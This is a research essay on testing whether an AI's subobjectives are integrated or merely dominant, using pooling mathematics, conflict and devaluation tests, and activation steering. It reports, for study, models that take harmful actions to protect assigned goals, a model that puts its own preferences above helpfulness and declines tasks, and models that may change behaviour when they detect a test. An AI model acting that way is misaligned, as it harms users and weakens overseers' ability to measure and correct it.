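The argument is also not evidence that the parts exist, since it shows only that a committee could produce the behaviour. A commenter on the post suggested that apparent unanimity may only be agreement among the subagents strong enough to block a decision. If so, a merely dominant subobjective could appear to have everyone's consent because the components that lose from it have no veto.

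### Subagents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops a mathematical counterpart to Ngo's informal view of an agent as a coalition. It represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A subagent that favours short answers, for example, gives them a high probability. This representation follows active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and then acts to make them happen.

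A subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because language models are trained to give a high log-probability to the text in their training data. That is a reason to apply the measure to the whole model's predictions, but using it to measure what the model's parts favour requires a further assumption. For example, a component that is good at predicting a villain's next line needn't make the model more likely to act like a villain.

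The system combines its subagents by logarithmic pooling. Each subagent i has a distribution Pᵢ and a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to one. The pooled probability of an outcome o is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the rule multiplies, an outcome that any one member considers almost impossible becomes unlikely in the pool, unless that member's weight is small. Linear pooling, the main alternative, takes the weighted average of the probabilities instead. It is equivalent to picking a member at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting that member decide.

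Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks. In most language models and classifiers, the last layer gives each possible output a score, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Adding logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, so if several parts of a network each add to the logits, the network is already pooling their contributions logarithmically.

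### The welfare gap

The welfare gap is a subagent's expected welfare when outcomes follow the pool, minus its expected welfare when they follow its own distribution. Lee and colleagues show that it equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and here measures how far the pool departs from the subagent's own distribution. A subagent can therefore gain only if the pool is more concentrated than its own distribution, by enough that the drop in entropy exceeds the divergence. A group is unanimous if no member's gap is negative, and strictly unanimous if every member gains.

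Two versions of the brief assistant illustrate this. In the first, its possible answers are short and complete, short with steps missing, or long and complete. The push towards brevity gives these answers probabilities of 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, and the push towards thoroughness gives them 0.75, 0.001 and 0.249. Both make the short, complete answer most likely and differ only in which answer comes second. In the second version, the possible answers are short, medium and long. The push towards brevity again gives 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, but the push towards thoroughness gives 0.001, 0.249 and 0.75. Gaps are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

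| Preferences | Pooling | Weights (brevity, thoroughness) | Pooled probabilities | Brevity's gap | Thoroughness's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite | Logarithmic | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.960, 0.020, 0.020 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Same favourite | Logarithmic | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.838, 0.160, 0.002 | +0.09 | −0.78 |
| Same favourite | Linear | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.750, 0.125, 0.125 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
| Opposite favourites | Logarithmic | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.607, 0.390, 0.003 | −0.17 | −4.16 |
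| Opposite favourites | Logarithmic | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.090, 0.820, 0.090 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Opposite favourites | Linear | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.376, 0.249, 0.376 | −2.48 | −2.48 |

To check the top row, we first compute the pool. The product for the shared favourite is 0.75, and for each of the other answers it is the square root of 0.249 × 0.001, or about 0.0158. Dividing by their total, 0.7816, gives 0.960, 0.020 and 0.020. Brevity's own entropy is 0.569, the pool's is 0.197 and the divergence is 0.246, so Brevity's gap is 0.569 − 0.197 − 0.246, or about 0.13. Pooling makes each member's second choice unlikely, because the other member gives it little probability, and moves most of the lost probability to the answer they both favour.

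When brevity and thoroughness have opposite favourites and brevity has nine tenths of the weight, brevity loses a little because the pool includes many more medium-length answers than brevity would produce alone. Thoroughness loses about 25 times as much. The gap here distinguishes strength from benefit, since brevity clearly has more weight but neither objective gains from the arrangement.

### Why two outcomes are too few

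With only two outcomes, strict unanimity is impossible. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first outcome, and x the probability that the pool gives it. The welfare gap then reduces to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ)).

The logarithm is positive if the member favours the first outcome, so that member gains only if the pool gives the outcome a higher probability than the member does. But a logarithmic pool of two different members always lies between them. If they give the outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, equal weights produce a pool of about 0.79, so the less certain member gains 0.08 and the more certain one loses 0.25. If the two favour opposite outcomes, both lose. A forced choice between two answers can therefore never show strict mutual benefit, whichever answer the model picks.

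A third outcome allows the arrangement in the table's top row, where members agree on a favourite and block each other's second choices. Lee and colleagues prove that strictly unanimous groups of any size exist when there are at least three outcomes. They also prove that some sets of subagents are incompatible, meaning that no choice of positive weights benefits them all.

Linear pooling can't benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. A member gains only if the pool is more concentrated than its own distribution, but averaging distributions produces one at least as spread out as the members are on average, so they can't all gain. In the shared-favourite case, linear pooling leaves the favourite at 0.75 and puts more probability on each member's least favourite answer than that member does, so both lose.

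Unanimity also depends on how finely an investigator divides the system. Lee and colleagues show that a subagent can gain from joining a pool while one of its parts loses. For example, a push towards clarity might benefit from being part of the assistant even if the push towards brevity inside it did not.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues also apply their model to the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Some users and researchers have observed that training a language model to be, say, helpful can make a hostile character easier to draw out, often through role-play. In Lee and colleagues' model, Luigi is a benevolent component. Another component is anti-aligned with Luigi if it tends to favour the outcomes Luigi disfavours, with more probable outcomes given more weight.

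Suppose training raises Luigi's weight by a small amount δ but keeps the change in the system's overall behaviour within a set limit. If the extra weight alone would change the behaviour by more than that limit, something else must offset part of the effect. The theorem gives a lower bound on the size of that offset.

The conditions for a special case that Lee and colleagues highlight can never all hold together. In this case, Waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and no aligned component loses weight, and they conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise. But the weights must add up to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no other aligned component loses any, Waluigi's weight must fall. Behaviour would then move towards Luigi by more than the limit allows.

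The general inequality doesn't have this problem, but its conclusion is weaker. If Luigi gains weight and behaviour hardly changes, then anti-aligned components must gain weight or other aligned components must lose it, or both. A developer who strengthened thoroughness while keeping the assistant's answers almost constant might strengthen brevity or might weaken something else that supported thorough answers.

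The result is also only first-order. It treats the effect of changing the weights as linear, and the error is negligible only for small changes. It also requires behaviour to stay nearly fixed, but developers often train a model to change its behaviour.

A second theorem, which Lee and colleagues call Waluigi shattering, compares two ways of making a set of bad outcomes less likely. The first strengthens Luigi, and the second deliberately brings Waluigi out and then suppresses it. Under the same small limit on how much the model changes, the second allows a strictly larger first-order reduction, because the hostile component adds another direction in which the model can be changed. The theorem concerns the best small step available, and experiments would have to test whether an actual training run finds it.

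### Whether mutual benefit is integration

The welfare gap has a clear advantage over a comparison of strengths, because a dominant component can have most of the weight and still fail the test. The second row of the table is close to what people usually mean by mere dominance. There, the combination raises welfare for brevity and lowers it for thoroughness, even though the same option scores highest on both.

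But that row differs from the one above only in the weights of its two components. Thoroughness starts to lose once brevity's weight passes about 0.63. So mutual benefit can depend on the components' relative strength, which the service criterion was meant to exclude. Lee and colleagues prove that a strictly unanimous system stays that way under sufficiently small changes to its overall behaviour, but the result doesn't cover large ones.

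Components with firm preferences also tend to score low on the test. Since neither the pool's entropy nor the divergence can be negative, no subagent can gain more than its own entropy. Suppose a subagent gives its favourite outcome a probability of 0.99 and the other two 0.009 and 0.001. If it is pooled equally with a partner that swaps those last two probabilities, it gains only 0.014 nats, and it could never gain more than 0.059 with any partner. An assistant's push to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone ought to be this firm. That push could be as well integrated as anything in the assistant and still show almost no benefit, while any weakening of it would register as a large loss.

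Part of the difficulty is that the model defines "acting alone" as producing outcomes at random in the proportions a subagent favours. Brevity, for example, would produce its favourite outcome only three quarters of the time. If it became more decisive by squaring and rescaling its probabilities, it would produce its favourite 90% of the time and raise its own welfare by 0.17 nats, more than it gains from its partner. If acting alone meant always producing the favourite, no partner could improve on that. The gains in the top row are therefore partly due to greater decisiveness, which a component could achieve without cooperating.

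The choice of baseline affects compromises even more. When the favourites are opposite and the weights equal, the pool gives medium answers 82% of the time. That may be a sensible settlement, but both components do 1.2 nats worse than they would with sole control of the assistant. Neither can have sole control, because they share one output. A fairer baseline might be a coin toss for control, which is equivalent to equal linear pooling. Both components do about 1.3 nats better under the compromise than under the coin toss. The needs in Dulberg and colleagues' agents raise the same issue. A module for one need could keep the agent beside that need's resource if it ran alone, so it may gain nothing from sharing the body, but it would be strange to deny that the need belongs to the agent.

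Mutual benefit isn't enough for integration either. Capture could leave every component with the dominant one's distribution. The pool would then have that distribution too, so every gap would be zero and the system would be unanimous, though not strictly. Strict unanimity rules out exact copies, and Lee and colleagues prove that it also rules out copies that differ only slightly from the pool. It doesn't rule out a component that has adopted the dominant one's favourite but kept a different second choice, as in the top row, where the numbers don't show how the two came to agree.

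Mutual benefit is best understood as a precise version of the coalition criterion, with a demanding baseline. A large loss for the weaker components is some reason to suspect mere dominance. If every component gains, the arrangement suits the components as they are now. But service also requires that the dominant component would give way when its subobjective no longer has a purpose, and a single set of distributions can't show whether it would.

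### Finding the subagents in a trained network

All of these calculations assume that the subagents are already known. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found them in any particular model. They describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline, and say that the components in a decomposition needn't correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona. Modular reinforcement learning agents have separate components with known rewards, but only because their designers built them that way.

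Behaviour alone can't identify the subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents. For example, the pool in the table's top row could come from the two components described there, which both gain 0.13 nats. It could also come from one component that gives the first outcome 99.98% and another that gives it 10% and divides the rest evenly. With equal weights, this second pair produces the same pooled probabilities, but its components lose about 0.4 and 1.3 nats. The same answers from the same assistant would count as mutual benefit or mutual harm, depending on which pair is inside it.

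Looking inside the network would narrow this down, because an investigator might measure how much each component adds to the logits. These measurements still wouldn't be enough, since a large contribution could come from a high weight or a firm preference. If the investigator assumes that equal weights produced the contributions behind the top row, both components gain. If the investigator instead assigns brevity a weight of 0.9 and thoroughness 0.1, and adjusts the firmness of their preferences to keep the contributions the same, brevity gains 0.18 nats and thoroughness loses 0.76, although the network hasn't changed.

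This is the scale problem again. Multiplying a module's values by ten keeps its order of preference but makes a mild preference almost absolute when softmax converts the values to probabilities. Values of 10 and 9 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while 100 and 90 become 0.99995 and 0.00005. The welfare gap has no definite value until someone decides how much of a component's influence is weight and how much is preference. One way to decide would be to find out what the component does when it controls the output by itself, which requires intervening on the network as well as recording its answers.

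## Behavioural tests: create a conflict, then change what is at stake

An investigator who can't look inside a system can still control the situations it faces. For the brief assistant, they would start with requests where brevity and thoroughness conflict, and count how often the assistant chooses each. They would then repeat the requests after changing how much a short answer harms or helps the user.

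### Counting wins

Brevity and thoroughness conflict only when a short answer would leave out something the user needs. The test therefore uses requests such as one for a procedure with eleven steps, rather than one for the capital of Peru, where the best answer is short anyway. The investigator runs many such requests several times each and sorts the answers into wins for brevity, wins for thoroughness and inconclusive answers. Brevity's dominance rate is its share of the wins.

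Runs in which the model never settles the conflict need to be counted separately. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with goals that it could protect only by doing some harm. In the most realistic version, where the model had to piece the situation together from a mailbox, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs. But it never settled the conflict either way in 84% of runs, so the low rate of harm doesn't show consistent refusal. Of the runs in which it did settle the conflict, about 17% or 18% ended in harm.

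An investigator who writes the conflicts by hand may favour cases that confirm a suspicion. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives them from Schwartz's Theory of Basic Human Values, which arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, which gives 12 core pairs, such as power and universalism. Brevity isn't one of the ten values, so this method wouldn't help test a habit that narrow. ConflictScope, an automated pipeline, has language models write scenarios in which values conflict and then play the user. In the tests for *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), its simulated user often referred to things that weren't there, such as student essays, and a model that asks for the missing essay hasn't favoured either value.

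Some of the best-known conflict tests used agents in mazes. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway. In 2023, Alex Turner and others studied similar agents that had trained with the cheese near that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, these agents sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, and were more likely to choose the cheese when it was close to where the two routes split. Training scores alone couldn't have revealed either tendency, because the corner and the cheese were in the same direction during training.

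When thoroughness loses, the assistant may have been unable to write the fuller answer. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating a model's abilities from subtasks, then measuring how far the model uses them on the whole task. Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully. An investigator could similarly check that the assistant can explain each of the eleven steps when asked about them one at a time.

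Another complication is that two assistants with the same 60% dominance rate can differ in consistency. One might be brief on the same 60 requests out of 100 every time, while the other is brief 60% of the time on every request. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes such cases by splitting a model's error into bias squared, which reflects a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, which reflects inconsistency. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence. If the fuller answer is always right and each short answer counts as an error of 1, both assistants have an average error of 0.6. The first assistant's error is all bias. For the second, bias squared is 0.36 and variance is 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 40%.

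*The Hot Mess of AI* is about errors in general, not competing objectives. It suggests that AI systems that behave badly often aren't pursuing any goal consistently. In its synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. If most of the assistant's short answers came from variance, there might be no stable push towards brevity to classify.

### What the wins leave open

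Suppose the assistant consistently favours brevity in 90% of conflicts. This could still be either because brevity is useful to users or because training over-rewarded it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people, whose actions can come from a goal, a habit or both, so it is hard to infer the source from behaviour alone.

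Testing more conflicts gives a fuller ranking of what a system prefers, but even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether one outcome ranks high only because it leads to another. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't count as a preference. They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average value and a spread. It predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Ajayi and colleagues used a stricter test and found much less orderly preferences.

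Ranking an outcome highly may not even make a model work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and these rankings predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They were promised that if their work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. A panel of language models, which didn't see the promises, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models were able to do better, since work done with a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work done without it.

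Jaipersaud and Creager found a much closer link between choice and action than Zhou and Ackerman did. They inserted either the harmful choice or a refusal into the transcript as the model's answer, then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful choice and about 3% of the time after the refusal. The two studies probably differ because Jaipersaud and Creager's model was carrying out a choice already in its transcript, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's models were supposed to work harder for an unrelated prize. To find out how strongly an assistant favours brevity, an investigator should therefore measure the length of its answers rather than rely on which of two answers it says it prefers.

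Forced choices also hide compromises. If the only options are a short answer and a complete one, the assistant can't offer a two-line summary followed by the eleven steps. In Lee and colleagues' pooling model, a choice between two outcomes can't show strict mutual benefit. When Jaipersaud and Creager let their model describe its next action in its own words, about 8% of responses took neither prepared side. When it chose from five tools, about 13% did. This group included escalating the problem and finding a safe alternative, though some of the responses may have been failures to engage.

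### Raising the cost

The investigator can next make brevity more harmful. Leaving out steps might at first slightly inconvenience the user, then waste their afternoon, and finally cause an injury. If the assistant chooses brevity just as often at every level, its other goals don't seem to limit its pursuit of brevity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, describes a related test. In interviews, the model had suggested changes it would like Anthropic to make to its situation. Anthropic tested whether these preferences, which it had not directly trained, would override the values of helpfulness and harmlessness, which it had trained. It asked the model to choose between one of the changes and being helpful or avoiding harm. The model chose the change over minor help, such as saving a user several hours, 83% of the time. It chose the change over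 avoiding a minor harm, such as writing an insulting message, only 12% of the time.

A preference can therefore dominate one objective and lose easily to another, so a dominance rate means little unless we know the competing objective. Anthropic also wrote situations with moderate and high stakes, but the published rates are for situations with minor stakes. These rates show what happens when the competing objective changes, but not whether the preference yields when more is at stake for the same objective.

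The rates also depended heavily on the prompt. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. But the 83% came from a prompt that began by saying that Anthropic's model welfare team was asking. Without that line, the rate was 59%. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the rate was 47% without the line, 80% with it, and 90% when the prompt noted that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Answers that stay consistent under small changes of wording can evidently still change with the framing.

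Naming the welfare team may also reveal what the test is about. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite the psychologist Martin Orne's term for such cues, demand characteristics. Orne found that people who work out what an experimenter expects can produce the expected behaviour. A language model might do the same without mentioning it, so a transcript with no comment on the test is weak evidence that this didn't happen. Hiding the conflict in ordinary requests and changing only the stakes helps, but a sudden mention of danger may still look like a test.

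The answer format also needs to stay constant. Jaipersaud and Creager gave their model the same fictional conflicts in three formats, and it chose harm 37.5% of the time with a forced choice, 47.8% in free text and 73.8% when it had to call a tool. Someone who compared low-stakes conversations with high-stakes tool use could mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the stakes.

Jaipersaud and Creager measured the effect of stakes within a single format. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts. Separately, they had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other, and used the results to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then predicted how strongly the model would favour harm in each conflict, using a multiple of the goal's importance minus a multiple of the harm's severity. On conflicts left out of the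 fitting, these predictions explained about 56% of the variation, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. The figure rose only to 59% when the effect of a goal was allowed to depend on the harm. A more severe harm therefore moved the model towards refusal by roughly the same amount whatever the goal.

A system that weighs costs and benefits should produce that result, but so should one in which the stronger of two competing objectives wins. If an assistant becomes less brief when a user might be injured, its objective of being thorough may simply have grown stronger while its objective of being brief stayed as strong as before. The result doesn't show that brevity depends on anything. Failure to yield isn't always a bad sign either, since an assistant should keep refusing to help poison someone almost regardless of what is at stake.

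A finer version of the test measures the point at which a system switches. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a fishing game in which players can persist with their current goal or abandon it. The indifference point is the value of abandoning at which a player is equally likely to do either, and a point above zero means that the player tends to persist for too long. Each model played 40 times, and most differed from the human averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close, but the human data were public and may have been in its training set. For the brief assistant, the equivalent would be the number of missing steps at which it is equally likely to choose brevity or thoroughness. If it still chooses brevity past the point where its other goals clearly favour the longer answer, the excess measures how far brevity is outside their control.

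### Making the outcome worthless

A devaluation test keeps the conflict the same but removes the reason for the subobjective. It comes from Adams and Dickinson's 1981 research on animal learning. *Predictive representations* (2024) counts studies of this kind among the key evidence that the brain has both a goal-directed system and a habitual one.

A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. *Investigating habits* recounts an early experiment by Adams that used lithium chloride. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should press less. If the lever has come to trigger pressing directly, the rat should keep pressing, because nothing has made pressing itself unpleasant.

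The lever has to deliver nothing during the test. If the sickening food came out, the rat could learn that pressing now had a bad result, and it might stop even if it had never pressed to get the food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that testing without the reward prevents this learning. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, but the model can still adjust to a user's complaints. Each test of the assistant should therefore take place in a new conversation, with no comment on its earlier answers.

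Adams found that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had trained moderately, but not if they had trained for much longer. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of replications. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many other studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. So an investigator can't assume that a tendency is insensitive to devaluation just because training reinforced it thousands of times.

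For a subobjective, a simple sensitivity score is

sensitivity = win rate before devaluation − win rate after devaluation.

Suppose brevity wins 90 out of 100 conflicts when users are reading on their phones between meetings. The investigator then repeats the requests for users with a large screen and a free afternoon. If brevity wins 15 of these, the score is 0.75. If it wins 88, the score is 0.02, although with samples of this size the true value could plausibly be from about −0.07 to 0.11. The score can't exceed the original win rate, so it is little help with a subobjective that rarely won originally.

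Any extra sentence in a prompt may change a model's answer, so the score needs a control. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a similar control. Before one test, each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had earned by pressing a lever. Before another, it drank a different flavour. The mice drank similar amounts each time, so fullness alone couldn't explain a drop in pressing after the earned flavour. For the assistant, the investigator could add an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the colour of the user's desk, and subtract any change it causes from the score.

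The wording of the devaluation also matters. "I have all afternoon" removes a reason for brevity, but "please don't leave anything out" strengthens thoroughness. The model could therefore give a longer answer to the second message even if its brevity didn't depend on any reason.

Adams showed whether pressing depended on the value of food, not whether the rat's appetite served its other goals. The unwilling addict's visits to his dealer are goal-directed, since he would probably stop going if the dealer ran out of the drug, but his craving is still dominant without being integrated. To test for integration, the investigator has to make the outcome worthless to the system's other goals while leaving it available. In the assistant's case, this means that it can still give a short answer, but the user no longer gains from the answer being short.

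### When a low score misleads

In human experiments, a failed devaluation can easily look like a habit. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people learned to press keys for two foods and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that food afterwards, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. Later groups couldn't reproduce the effect of training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits in people. Two other groups found that most participants kept pressing whether they had trained for one day or three, and concluded that the task could create habits in a day.

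Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the food, perhaps to save for later or because they thought earning more of it counted as doing well. The group repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Training for three days rather than one made no difference, and far fewer people behaved as if from habit. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the group reanalysed the two earlier datasets, habit-like pressing again depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

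A language model may misunderstand a devaluation too. The assistant might not connect a large screen with the length of its answer, or it might assume that people with a free afternoon still like to read quickly. The investigator can check this in a separate conversation by describing the user and asking whether a short answer would still be better for them. If the assistant answers no but still favours brevity in the test, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

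Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, a devaluation experiment for AI agents that includes a similar check. They would train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues for rewards, one briefly and one at length. They would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it was worthless, and test the agent without feedback. They would also test whether the agent still knew which response earned which outcome. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, where an agent might persist because it knows too little about outcomes or because its habits are too strong.

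They also worry that a language model could behave the way its training texts say people with habits behave. They would therefore have other models forecast the results beforehand, and if a result fit a theory but the forecasts had already predicted it, they would discount the match. This precaution is important for claims about human psychology but matters less for the brief assistant, because the aim there is to find out whether it stops being brief when brevity has no purpose, wherever it learned to stop. But the same worry returns if the assistant is only predicting how an assistant would answer a request, rather than actually answering it.

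Time pressure can also produce habitual behaviour in a system that is capable of adjusting. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer fast, but the same people adjusted to the new values when they had longer to prepare. A model with its reasoning switched off may be in a similar position. If brevity's score is low without reasoning and high with it, the assistant's other goals can regulate brevity, but only when the assistant works through the request first.

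### Devaluation in trained networks

No published study seems to apply the full test to a subobjective that a language model acquired in training. Arghal and colleagues came close when they made the key in their grid useless, and their results would give a sensitivity of 0.83. That figure isn't quite a difference between win rates, because fetching the key didn't conflict with reaching the goal while the door was there. The model still took the useless key in 17% of runs, which fits their broader finding that irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it.

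Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other only 20%. If a model values the starting situations for what they lead to, a formula based on the value of the endings should predict how it ranks them. The formula fitted larger models better, but the fit stayed poor when they replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones. So the larger models' preferences depended on the link between means and end. But these were stated preferences about imagined situations, and a push towards brevity that shapes every answer might not depend on its purpose in the same way.

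Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview independently for Anthropic, varied whether anyone wanted a task done. The model wrote what Eleos calls "corporate positivity-speak" without protest when instructed to. When Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether these tasks got done, it declined many of them, though it didn't do so with other mundane tasks. Its willingness to write positivity-speak apparently depended on somebody wanting it. Its willingness to do the other tasks may have depended on this too, because devaluation reveals a dependence only if the system has some reason to do otherwise. The model had reported reluctance about positivity-speak, but it may have had no comparable reason to decline the other tasks.

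All of these changes reach the model through its prompt. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test for language models that gives no feedback in words. A model would explore a maze containing gold and mould. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. This direction may represent how well things are going for the model, and the experimenter would apply a large positive push along it for gold and a large negative one for mould. The experimenter would then test the model without steering, reverse the two pushes, and test again. If the model had learned from the steering, it should now seek mould and avoid gold.

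Nobody has reported running this version, and it would be a weaker test of integration than the rat experiment. Adams devalued the food away from the lever, so the rats had to connect the new value with their old action. In the maze, the reversed steering would follow the moves themselves, so a model could learn the new pattern move by move even if its earlier preference for gold had never depended on a purpose. To match Adams's test more closely, the experimenter would have to change the value of gold outside the maze and then see whether the model still looked for it.

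Even a well-run devaluation has trouble showing whether an aim is integrated or merely dominant when the system pursues that aim for its own sake. Suppose an assistant values honesty for itself. It might stay honest when a particular user no longer benefits, but not when telling the truth would betray someone's secret. A merely dominant push towards honesty, if moderately strong, could produce the same results by persisting after devaluation and giving way to a stronger push. Making the push towards honesty much stronger should separate the two cases, but a prompt can't reliably do that without changing the rest of the system.

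## Internal tests: strengthen or remove the component and watch the rest

An investigator with access to the network can change the strength of a push directly and leave the prompt alone.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer in a stack updates these numbers by adding its output to them. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a logit, or score, for every possible next token.

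Because the layers' contributions add up, an investigator can add another, which is called steering. The investigator picks a direction in the activations, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds the result at some layer while the model runs. One way to find a direction is to compare the model's activations under contrasting instructions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for honesty. They gave a model pairs of instructions that differed only in telling it to admit a past failure or to deflect questions about it, then trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. For the brief assistant, one instruction in each pair could ask for a short answer and the other for a full one.

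Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions without choosing a contrast in advance. It is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at once. These directions are called features or latents, and many correspond to a recognisable topic or style.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. An investigator can subtract a feature's current activity, or replace an attention head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text.

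### What each result would suggest

If brevity is integrated into the assistant's goals, removing it should disrupt other functions. Answers to quick factual questions, for example, might start to ramble and contain more mistakes. If brevity is merely dominant, removing it should do little harm, and when it is strengthened, the assistant's other objectives should counteract the change because brevity does not help achieve them.

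This second prediction needs care, because the other goals should also resist an integrated subobjective once it goes beyond its purpose. Resistance to a large increase rules out complete capture, since something in the system still opposes the increase, but it may oppose only the excess.

Raising the steering strength in small steps would help show whether the system regulates brevity. If it does, the opposing push should grow as brevity increases, at least until the steering is too strong for the model to write coherently.

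### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic publicly demonstrated a component that was simply strong. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature that became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

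Anthropic put the altered model online for a limited time. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that the name would suit the bird's striking orange colour.

The bridge wasn't part of what Claude 3 Sonnet pursued, since it came to dominate only because someone had raised its feature's activation. But nothing in the pelican answer looks like resistance. The model understood the request, offered a name and gave a reason for it, so its other abilities accommodated the bridge and even made it sound sensible. Smooth cooperation between a component and the rest of the system is therefore poor evidence of integration, as is a plausible reason for what the component does.

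### Recovering from an imposed push

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model does resist. They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated topic. To keep it unrelated, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer to each question. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

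Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did the scoring. It counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started again, with words like "wait, that's not right". In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. Llama began with standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

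Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. In 3.8% of all steered trials, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. McKenzie and colleagues call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance. The four smaller models each recovered in less than 1% of trials, and the researchers can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since the large model also recovered in 3.6% of 278 trials when the steering directions came from Wikipedia articles instead.

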